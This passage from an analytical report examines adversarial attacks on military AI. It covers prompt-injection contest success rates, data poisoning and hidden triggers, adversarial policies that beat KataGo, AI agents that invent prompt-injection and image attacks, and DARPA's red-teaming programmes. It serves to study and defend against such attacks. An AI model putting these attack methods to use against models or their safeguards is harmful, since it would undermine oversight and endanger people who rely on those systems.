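Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest with prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An enemy who sends text into a classified system would know far less.

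The best recent models do better. In a benchmark that grew out of such contests, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave way to 0.1 per cent of single attacks, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. For most models from other companies, the figure after 15 tries was between 24 and 53 per cent, though it is unclear which safeguards those models had. The number of tries matters because small risks add up. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

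1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.1 per cent, this gives 1.5 per cent after 15 tries and 63 per cent after 1,000. The measured 1.0 per cent is lower, probably because a model that resists one attack tends to resist similar ones. Still, an enemy whose radio traffic is constantly intercepted can send thousands of messages at almost no cost.

An attacker who can learn from failures is harder to stop. Anthropic also reports a test in which an attack program had 200 tries at each of 40 coding tasks. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 tasks without extra detectors and in 18 with them. A real attack would probably succeed less often, because the program had trained on the same tasks and an enemy rarely sees what a military model writes. Without the detectors, the program succeeded against the cheaper Sonnet 5 in only seven tasks, so the more capable model was less safe in this test.

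Newer models are not always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline. None of these tests covers the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that the Pentagon now uses in Maven, and none uses real intelligence material.

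### The lack of military cases

Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of the four main cases in the memorandum involves a military system. In 2016 users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly taught it to misbehave. A 2018 research study showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The 2023 case concerns how small changes to Wikipedia and to LAION, a public collection of images, can reach the models that learn from them. The case closest to a hostile state operation is the Pravda network, a set of Russian-linked sites that places content where language models may later pick it up. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed poisoning and hidden triggers in experiments, and that these could plausibly affect military systems.

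The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. An army that found a poisoned model would probably keep it secret, and many might never detect one. Hershkovitz points out that a poisoned supply or maintenance model would seem to be drifting naturally, and that analysts often can't easily check a satellite classifier's output on the ground.

Another reason to expect few such attacks so far is that an enemy who posts poisoned pictures may never learn whether an army trained on them, whereas one who puts out a decoy can see whether anyone shoots at it.

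## Can a stronger AI find and exploit a simpler one's weaknesses?

An attacker who can watch how a model responds can improve a deception by trial and error, and a program can do this far faster than a person. The method works best when the attacker has a copy of the target model to practise on. The attacking program does not have to be stronger overall than its target. In the clearest demonstration, a program that loses to amateurs at the board game Go beat a program that plays better than any human.

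### How an automated attacker works

The program tries many deceptions, such as paint patterns, on the target model or a simulation of it. It keeps those that lower the model's confidence most, changes them slightly and tries again. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this quickly. At 100 pictures a second, for example, testing 1,000 paint patterns on 100 pictures each takes about 17 minutes. The confidence scores help guide the search even when a pattern fails. If a pattern lowers the confidence from 0.82 to 0.79, the recogniser still reports the truck, but the attacker learns that similar patterns are worth trying.

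On a battlefield, the attacker sees only whether a weapon hit a truck. If it takes about 430 trips to tell whether one kind of paint halves the risk of a hit, testing 1,000 patterns would take 430,000 trips. The result of each trip also depends on the weather, the jamming and the drone's operator. The attacker would therefore do better to search for patterns on a copy of the weapon's AI model, or on a similar model if the attack is likely to transfer, and test only the best few in battle.

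*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of automated attacks, describes a method in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another model breaks its rules. The method succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time with only about 20 queries.

### The program that beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines for each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

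The attacking program, called the adversary, could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started with random weights of its own and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early, weaker version and later the strongest one with more and more search. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

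When KataGo played without search, the first adversary could lure it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

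The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the second adversary found a different trick. This adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround the group with a ring. It then encircles the ring, and KataGo misses many chances to save it, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so anyone relying on that estimate would have had no warning.

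This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a fast home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, or 2,223 days on a single graphics chip.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary, although the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. The adversary had found a type of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly, and it needed little other skill at Go to beat KataGo.

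Having a copy to practise on made a large difference. Against two other superhuman programs that it had not trained on, the adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games, learned the ring trick and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo program on a public server. Other people used the trick to beat several other leading programs. Once a search has found a weakness that people can understand, they may be able to exploit it without a computer or a copy of the target.

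### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developer set 0.08 per cent of the program's training games to start from positions that showed the ring trick. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against an updated version. After more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's own defence, with a larger and more varied set of positions. In the second, they trained an adversary, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often the most successful adversaries won.

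| Defence | Wins against 512 visits | Wins against 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prepared positions | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| Different neural network | – | 78% |

The 91 per cent came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from recapturing. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. The differences look trivial to a person, but what KataGo learned about one ring did not reliably carry over to the next. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never see such positions.

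The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits had used less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing power, but it won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. Training KataGo to beat known attacks also took much less computing power than training the adversaries, which used 18 times as much during the nine rounds. But a defender also has to prepare for attacks nobody has found yet.

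*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result from retraining models that correct errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut an automated attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak point.

Programs that play games other than Go also have this problem. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned poker and other games by self-play against an attacker that could remove some of their options. Choosing which options to remove worked 2.2 times as well as removing them at random in a small poker game and 4.8 times as well in the largest one. Few enemies can remove an opponent's options this directly, though jamming a radio link comes close.

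### AI agents that design attacks

People designed the training method for the Go adversaries, but language-model agents can now do some of this design work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of 75 defended image classifiers, 51 from real research projects and 24 simplified for teaching. An agent had to get the classifier running, work out how to calculate its gradient, test the fast gradient sign method and then build a stronger, multi-step attack. It succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell by more than half. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

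In the final version of the study, Carlini and colleagues report that the agents together broke 87 per cent of the simplified defences but only 37 per cent of the real ones. Messy code was a large part of the difficulty. In the earlier tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a common software library. The agents used models from 2025 or before, and today's models are much better at programming, so they would probably break more than 37 per cent of the real defences.

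In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new attack methods against language models. Each agent received more than 30 published methods and their results, wrote a new one, tested it and tried again. The best new method made a model trained to resist prompt injection obey planted text in every test, compared with 82 per cent for the best older method. The agents had developed it on smaller, unrelated models, but each attack must still be built using the target's weights. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing ideas, and agents without the published methods did much worse.

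Automated attackers that keep learning also remain more effective as their targets improve. *SIR* (2026) tested attacks on agents that operate a computer. A fixed, hand-written prompt injection worked 16 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 4 per cent on Opus 4.8 and never on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An automated attacker that applied lessons from one task to the next still succeeded at a substantial rate on all three.

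### Flaws in trusted software

AI can also find ordinary programming errors, which may let an attacker take control of a computer without fooling any model. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team independently found both some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers with AI help took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into a working attack.

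OpenAI's security work had already found other flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026), including a 23-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, 34 in FreeBSD and ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser. Calif cautions that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, and that no model can yet find every bug from a simple prompt. Calif used only generally available models, so an enemy with the right experts could do the same.

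Military systems also run on software, including the programs that move a target from one screen to the next. PHP's code is public, but an enemy would have to steal a military program or extract it from captured equipment, and then find a way to reach the computers that run it. The owner already has the code and can search it for weaknesses first.

### What carries over to weapons

The Go results suggest that a model can be very good at its job and still be easy to fool. KataGo was far better than any human, yet it lost to an opponent that could only place stones or pass. A target recogniser is usually less reliable than KataGo, and an enemy can change the scene in far more ways. The researchers also attacked a fixed program, and a simple recogniser trained on fixed data stays the same until somebody updates it.

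The win rates do not carry over to weapons, because the adversary practised on an exact copy of its opponent, in a game with exact rules, and always learned who had won. An enemy with a captured munition might have an exact copy of the model, but would have to simulate the light, the mud and the camera's movements. Errors in that simulation would lead the search towards patterns that work only in the simulation. Nobody has publicly shown an automated search that defeats a fielded weapon.

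### When two automated systems face each other

An air defence system that fires automatically reacts to what the enemy does, and the enemy can watch the reaction. This could give the enemy better observations than it usually gets in a war. What follows is inference from the experiments and simple arithmetic.

Suppose a defence system opens fire when a drone comes within a certain distance, and an attacker wants to find that distance to within 10 metres. If it lies somewhere between 0 and 10 kilometres, there are 1,000 possibilities. Each drone the attacker sends can rule out half of them, so ten drones are enough:

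2¹⁰ = 1,024

If the system reacts as expected only 80 per cent of the time, the attacker could repeat each test nine times and go by the majority. That takes 90 drones and still gives a wrong answer almost one time in five, but an attacker with cheap decoys might be able to afford it. A human crew that fires less predictably or an automated system that varies its behaviour is harder to measure.

The attacker could use what it learns to send decoys that only just trigger the system, until the interceptors run out. It could also provoke the system into firing or switching on a radar, so that a second drone can locate it. If the system automatically returns fire at the source of an attack, the attacker could launch from beside a clinic to draw fire towards it. Parts of this have happened without an automated search. Russian decoys draw fire from Ukrainian crews, and the printed umbrella lured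 consumer drones to within capture range.

Two automated systems could also provoke each other by accident. Suppose each side answers every incoming drone with *a* or *b* drones of its own, on average. One full exchange then multiplies the number of drones by *a* × *b*. If both numbers are 1.2 and one side launches a single drone after a false alarm, ten exchanges lead to:

(1.2 × 1.2)¹⁰ ≈ 38 drones

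If each response takes 15 seconds, this takes five minutes. If both numbers are 0.9, the exchange soon dies out. Neither army is likely to know the other's number, so neither can be sure beforehand whether the exchange will die out. An officer could stop the exchange, but would first have to notice it and work out that the original alarm was false.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that a physical autonomous weapon beyond human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which limits the damage it can do. They worry more about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, because software can copy itself. A state might set up such an agent to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership, and an enemy or a fault could then trigger it. They found no public evidence that any state had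 deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. AI tools could already handle most stages of a cyberattack separately, but could not yet reliably plan and direct a whole operation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report growing evidence that state-linked groups use AI to assist real cyberattacks, though this is still far from automatic retaliation.

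## How far do technical defences and testing help?

Developers have several ways to make a model harder to fool, and most help against the attacks their designers had in mind. None protects a target recogniser against everything an enemy can do to a scene, and some make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Testing has a similar weakness, because an enemy can look for a deception the testers did not try.

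### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the best-studied defence. At each step, the training program attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right label to the altered pictures. In symbols, it looks for the weights that do the following:

minimise the average of [the largest *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*) with |*dᵢ*| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*]

The part in brackets is the attacker's search for the most damaging change *d*, and the rest is ordinary training.

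RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, records each one's accuracy with and without an attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of these models with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the most robust model labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. It still labels 75.28 per cent correctly when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The same attack typically reduces an undefended model's accuracy to almost zero.

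The best undefended model gets 99.5 per cent of ordinary pictures right, so the defended one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design, the defended CIFAR-10 models lose 7.6 percentage points on average. The defended models for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, lose 8.5 points. These ImageNet models average 73.1 per cent on ordinary pictures and 46.7 per cent under an attack half as strong. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so better ones may exist.

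Any accuracy lost to adversarial training would affect an army every day, whether or not an enemy attacked. Suppose the training doubled a recogniser's false alarm rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Among 980 civilian trucks, the recogniser would wrongly flag 98 instead of 49.

The scores also measure resistance to faint changes across a whole picture, whereas an enemy is more likely to use paint, nets or stickers. The evidence is thinner for detectors that work on aerial pictures. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, report that one earlier defence lowered a detector's ordinary score by 36 per cent, and that another requires training from scratch on a large dataset. They had fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures of cars, so they tried a simpler method, blacking out the background and covering part of each car with random pixels. In a final training stage they added the original pictures, so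 that the model would not treat everything that wasn't black as a car.

The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on ordinary pictures. Under attack, it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and results with printed patches were similar. Black bars in the training pictures had similarly helped Stein and colleagues' detector with camouflage. But the main tests used a fixed camera above a street and a single patch on each car's roof, which is much easier to handle than what a drone would see over a battlefield.

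### Proofs that cover small changes

Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a set size alters a model's answer. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no ordinary test can do. One common method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes the most common label. If a share *p* of the noisy copies gets that label, no change smaller than *R* can alter the result:

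*R* = *s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *s* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. With *s* = 0.25 and *p* = 90 per cent, *R* is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

That is very little. In the linear example, the attacker changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, which a person would not notice. The size of that change is:

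√(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.0

This is three times the size that the proof covers. Turning one pixel from black to white is also a change of size 1.0, so a sticker is far outside the guarantee.

Randomised smoothing is also slow. Wang, Lau and colleagues call it impractical for video because it needs thousands of runs of the model per frame. They also say that ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, fails against large patches or several patches at once. The proof that a certified defence provides shows only that the model's answer is stable, so it can also apply to a wrong answer, such as labelling a truck full of irrigation pipes as military.

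### Checking, refusing and retraining

Some defences search a picture for patches before the recogniser uses it, either with another trained model or by measuring how irregular each part of the picture is, and cover whatever looks suspicious. According to Wang, Lau and colleagues, attackers can design new patches to get past a trained patch detector. Another defence compresses the picture to remove fine detail, but this fails against attackers who prepare for it, and printed patches are usually smooth enough to survive it anyway. A military check also has to leave real camouflage alone, because a program that covered every irregular texture could hide a camouflaged tank from the recogniser.

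Software can also be designed to pass the picture to a person or break off the attack when its confidence is low. This helps with blurred or unfamiliar pictures, but a deceived model often gives its wrong answer a high confidence score. The Go-playing program KataGo, for example, put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, recommends showing operators how reliable a model's confidence scores are and how long ago its training data was last compared with current conditions.

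An enemy can also exploit a rule that stops a weapon from attacking when its confidence is low. If a munition breaks off whenever its confidence falls below 0.9, the enemy only has to use paint that pushes it below that threshold. Near civilians, breaking off by mistake is usually better than striking by mistake. But if a ship's air defence system holds fire by mistake, the ship could be lost.

Retraining works well once developers know what has changed, though an enemy can then change its camouflage again. The Pentagon had to retrain Maven's image-recognition models after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the models had been trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and were of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until developers added satellite images of the country.

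### Two sensors

A second sensor can provide the independent check that a simplistic implementation lacks. Suppose a decoy fools a camera 30 per cent of the time and a thermal sensor 20 per cent of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance that it fools both is:

0.30 × 0.20 = 6%

An enemy who knows about both sensors can build a decoy with a heater inside, so that the two sensors tend to fail together. In the worst case, every decoy that fools the thermal sensor also fools the camera. The chance of fooling both then rises to 20 per cent, the same as for the thermal sensor alone, and the camera adds no protection.

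The benefit also depends on how the software combines the two results. If it reports a target only when both sensors detect one, a decoy has to fool both sensors, but an enemy hiding a real vehicle has to fool only one. The table uses the same error rates for both kinds of deception.

| | Independent failures | Failures that fully overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors fooled | 6% | 20% |
| At least one fooled | 44% | 30% |

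If two sensors fail independently and both must detect a target, 6 per cent of decoys succeed but 44 per cent of hidden vehicles get through. If one detection is enough, 44 per cent of decoys succeed and 6 per cent of hidden vehicles get through. A weapon that attacks by itself should probably require both sensors to agree, because attacking a false target can kill a civilian. A surveillance system can report anything that either sensor finds, if somebody has time to check the extra reports.

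### Why passing a test says little about an enemy who adapts

A test shows how often a system resists the attacks that the testers chose. Suppose one paint pattern in 1,000 fools a recogniser. Testers who try 100 random patterns have a 90 per cent chance of finding none that works:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

An enemy who tries 5,000 patterns on a copy of the model has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that fools it, and can then paint that pattern on every truck. The testers correctly measured how the model handles an average pattern, but this understates the risk because the enemy will use the most effective pattern it can find.

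Researchers have repeatedly overrated their own defences for this reason. *Auto-ART* reports that when the developers of AutoAttack, the standard attack that RobustBench uses, retested more than 50 defended models, they found most of the original results were too high by over 10 percentage points. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks designed around the likely weaknesses of each of thirteen published defences. The attacks got past all thirteen.

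How robust a defence appears can also depend on which standard attack is used to test it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one defended ImageNet model labelled 48.4 per cent of pictures correctly under projected gradient descent but 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack. Tests of language models have the same problem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that many published tests use fixed attacks and so overestimate how secure a defence is against an attacker who knows about it.

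A better test lets skilled attackers study the defence and keep trying. Most defences will probably fail eventually, so the useful result is how much time, money and access the attackers needed.

### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, first concentrated on building defences. DARPA (2019) announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected only against specific attacks known in advance. For GARD, researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE and elsewhere produced a public platform for testing defences, a toolbox of attacks and a dataset for studying printed patches, according to DARPA's *GARD* page.

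DARPA's GARD programme was due to end in 2024, and DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against stickers and digital noise, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). He described the danger as software mistaking a tank for a school bus, but gave no figure for how often the defences prevent such errors.

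A year later DARPA launched SABER, which concentrates on attack. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, its manager, Bastian (2025), told potential bidders that attacks on AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". According to Bastian, nobody was testing military systems this way, so the lack of demonstrated attacks does not mean that the systems are safe.

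SABER's red team may attack a working system at any point, from the scenery to the training database. DARPA's call for proposals for SABER (2025) sets out two exercises of nine months each, with four week-long experiments in each. Lockheed Martin's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). If DARPA counts its planned months from that start date, the schedule is:

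| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Helicopter-style drone |
| Likely sensors | Camera, thermal, GPS, laser ranging, radar | Camera, possibly thermal |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Dates | June 2026 to February 2027 | March to November 2027 |

The red team has to deal with several sensors at once, and DARPA will vary how much the team knows about the system. Kitware (2026), a software firm with a $4 million contract, is developing physical attacks. BAE Systems also has a contract, worth about $3.9 million (SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026).

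No results from the SABER exercises were public by early December 2026. They may stay secret, because participants need security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication, according to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on SABER (2025).

DARPA plans to score the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 10 to 6 metres a second, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.4, the score is 2.0. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40 per cent during each exercise, which would take it to 2.8 in this example. The team could achieve that by roughly halving the time and cost, without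 slowing the vehicle any further. Cutting the cost matters because an enemy can repeat cheap attacks, but a higher score alone does not show that the vehicle is easier to stop.

SABER also leaves two large gaps. It does not cover language models, such as those that now help Maven's users rank targets. The red team will share what it learns with the teams that supply the vehicles, but improving the vehicles' defences is outside the programme.

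### Certification before the contract

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress should require military AI systems to pass a certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. Each system would come with a model card, a standard document that lists:

- what the training data represent and what they leave out
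- the conditions in which testers have validated the model
- the conditions in which it is likely to get worse, and its known failures
- the uses for which it is suitable, and those for which it is not

ARI argues that early choices about data and testing largely determine how well people can oversee a system once it is in service. A card for the early Maven models would have warned users that the training pictures came from Afghanistan and the Middle East. It would help less against an adaptive enemy, because it can list only the failures that testers have found. It would also be useful to that enemy, so the army would have to keep parts of it secret.

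Ruzic wants red teams to have the power to block a system. He writes that programme managers can currently read a red team's findings, declare the risk acceptable and go ahead. He also wants contracts to require a record of where the training data came from, and commanders to have clear authority to switch off a system that behaves erratically. These checks would be separate from many states' legal reviews of new weapons.

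The main objection is that slow approval leads to deaths. If a drone design is useful for three months before the enemy adapts, a six-week approval leaves soldiers without it for half that time. Ruzic replies that a few weeks of testing take less time than the months of disruption after a serious accident. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Iraq, killing both crew members, and the allies took months to resolve the resulting friction.

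That is a good argument for testing a system that an army will use for years, especially one that can hit friendly aircraft. It is weaker for a cheap drone at the front, where the army may lose more people by waiting than by accepting some failures. Certification before the contract also covers only one version of a model, which a drone maker may replace within weeks.

One compromise is to do the slow tests once and automatically repeat a shorter set after every update. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends this kind of continuous testing. It describes a program that searches simulations for situations where a car's automatic brakes fail, and suggests using the same method to find jamming or deception that defeats a drone's target recogniser. Such a search could run overnight, but it would find only weaknesses that the simulation reproduces.

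Certification would also need testers, and the Pentagon has cut their number. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The office is a SABER partner, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, so fewer people may be available to use any methods the programme develops.

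Deadlines have shortened at the same time. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adoption at "wartime speed" and aims to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. In September the department also announced plans to order about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. If thousands of drones carry the same recogniser, any weakness that testers miss will be in all of them.

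## Does a human decision-maker catch a manipulated recommendation?

People can catch a manipulated recommendation if they can check it against evidence the enemy has not tampered with. American commanders say that people will keep making the final decision to strike. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. But leaving the decision to a commander does not ensure that such a check is possible, because an enemy can still change the information the commander relies on.

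To notice this, the person who approves a strike needs:

- **Time** to look at the evidence as well as the recommendation.
- **Independent evidence**, such as a second sensor or the original of a translated message.
- **Knowledge of how the system fails**, so that an odd result raises suspicion.
- **Freedom to refuse** without damage to a career. Modern War Institute points out that commanders who trust their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look reckless, whereas those who followed the AI can say they used the best tool available.

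### Experiments on trust in AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice pictures with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

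People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with a peak of 25 per cent among people with some background and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more trusting than none. But these rates include switches to the right answer, and participants had good reason to take advice, since they got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right on average, barely better than guessing.

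Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first study. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public group.

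Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 rounds

The study reports 516, so it evidently kept nearly all of them. In rounds with wrong AI advice, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

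The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which probably overstates their distrust. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so this would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure is probably so high because the study counts advice as followed only when somebody changes their answer, which leaves out people whose first answer was already right.

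The cadets' result is encouraging, but it may not hold in war, for several reasons. The AI's advice was wrong half the time, whereas a useful targeting system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors of this kind when the software is consistently accurate. An enemy who corrupts one recommendation in a thousand therefore benefits from the trust people develop when the other 999 are right. The wrong advice in the experiment was also random, but an enemy would choose errors that are hard to notice. Finally, the experiment did not test whether people notice things the software fails to report.

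Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible when the concern is ordinary errors, but it gives no protection against a backdoor that the tests missed.

An experiment closer to real targeting found too little trust in AI. According to its abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system that supports military targeting. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they found no automation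 bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not approve whatever software recommends. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a manipulation, because a soldier can be reluctant to approve a strike without being able to tell a false recommendation from a true one. The detail that restored trust could also help an enemy who has corrupted the underlying data, since showing more of that data may only make the recommendation more convincing.

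Other experiments did find that people trusted AI too much. In the simulated drone strikes of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random AI advice cut participants' accuracy by about 20 per cent, although they were less easily swayed towards harming people. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from scanning results. No one who saw only the results chose person C, but 35 per cent of those told that AI had chosen C did the same. Some said they did so because AI does not make mistakes.

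Bad advice can also have lasting effects. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An army that discovers a poisoned model may therefore have to retrain its analysts as well as replace the model.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, American crews could stop their Patriot air defence missiles from firing, but Patriots still shot down two allied aircraft. The incidents are relevant because the crews had to decide quickly whether to believe a computer. However, the Patriot classified aircraft and missiles by fixed rules rather than a trained model, and no enemy was trying to deceive it.

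The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing both men on board. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found problems with almost everything the crew needed:

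- They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also had not loaded one of the two sets of codes for querying friendly aircraft.
- Their training covered generic threats and gave little practice in spotting false alarms. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because it covered types from all over the world.
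- The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

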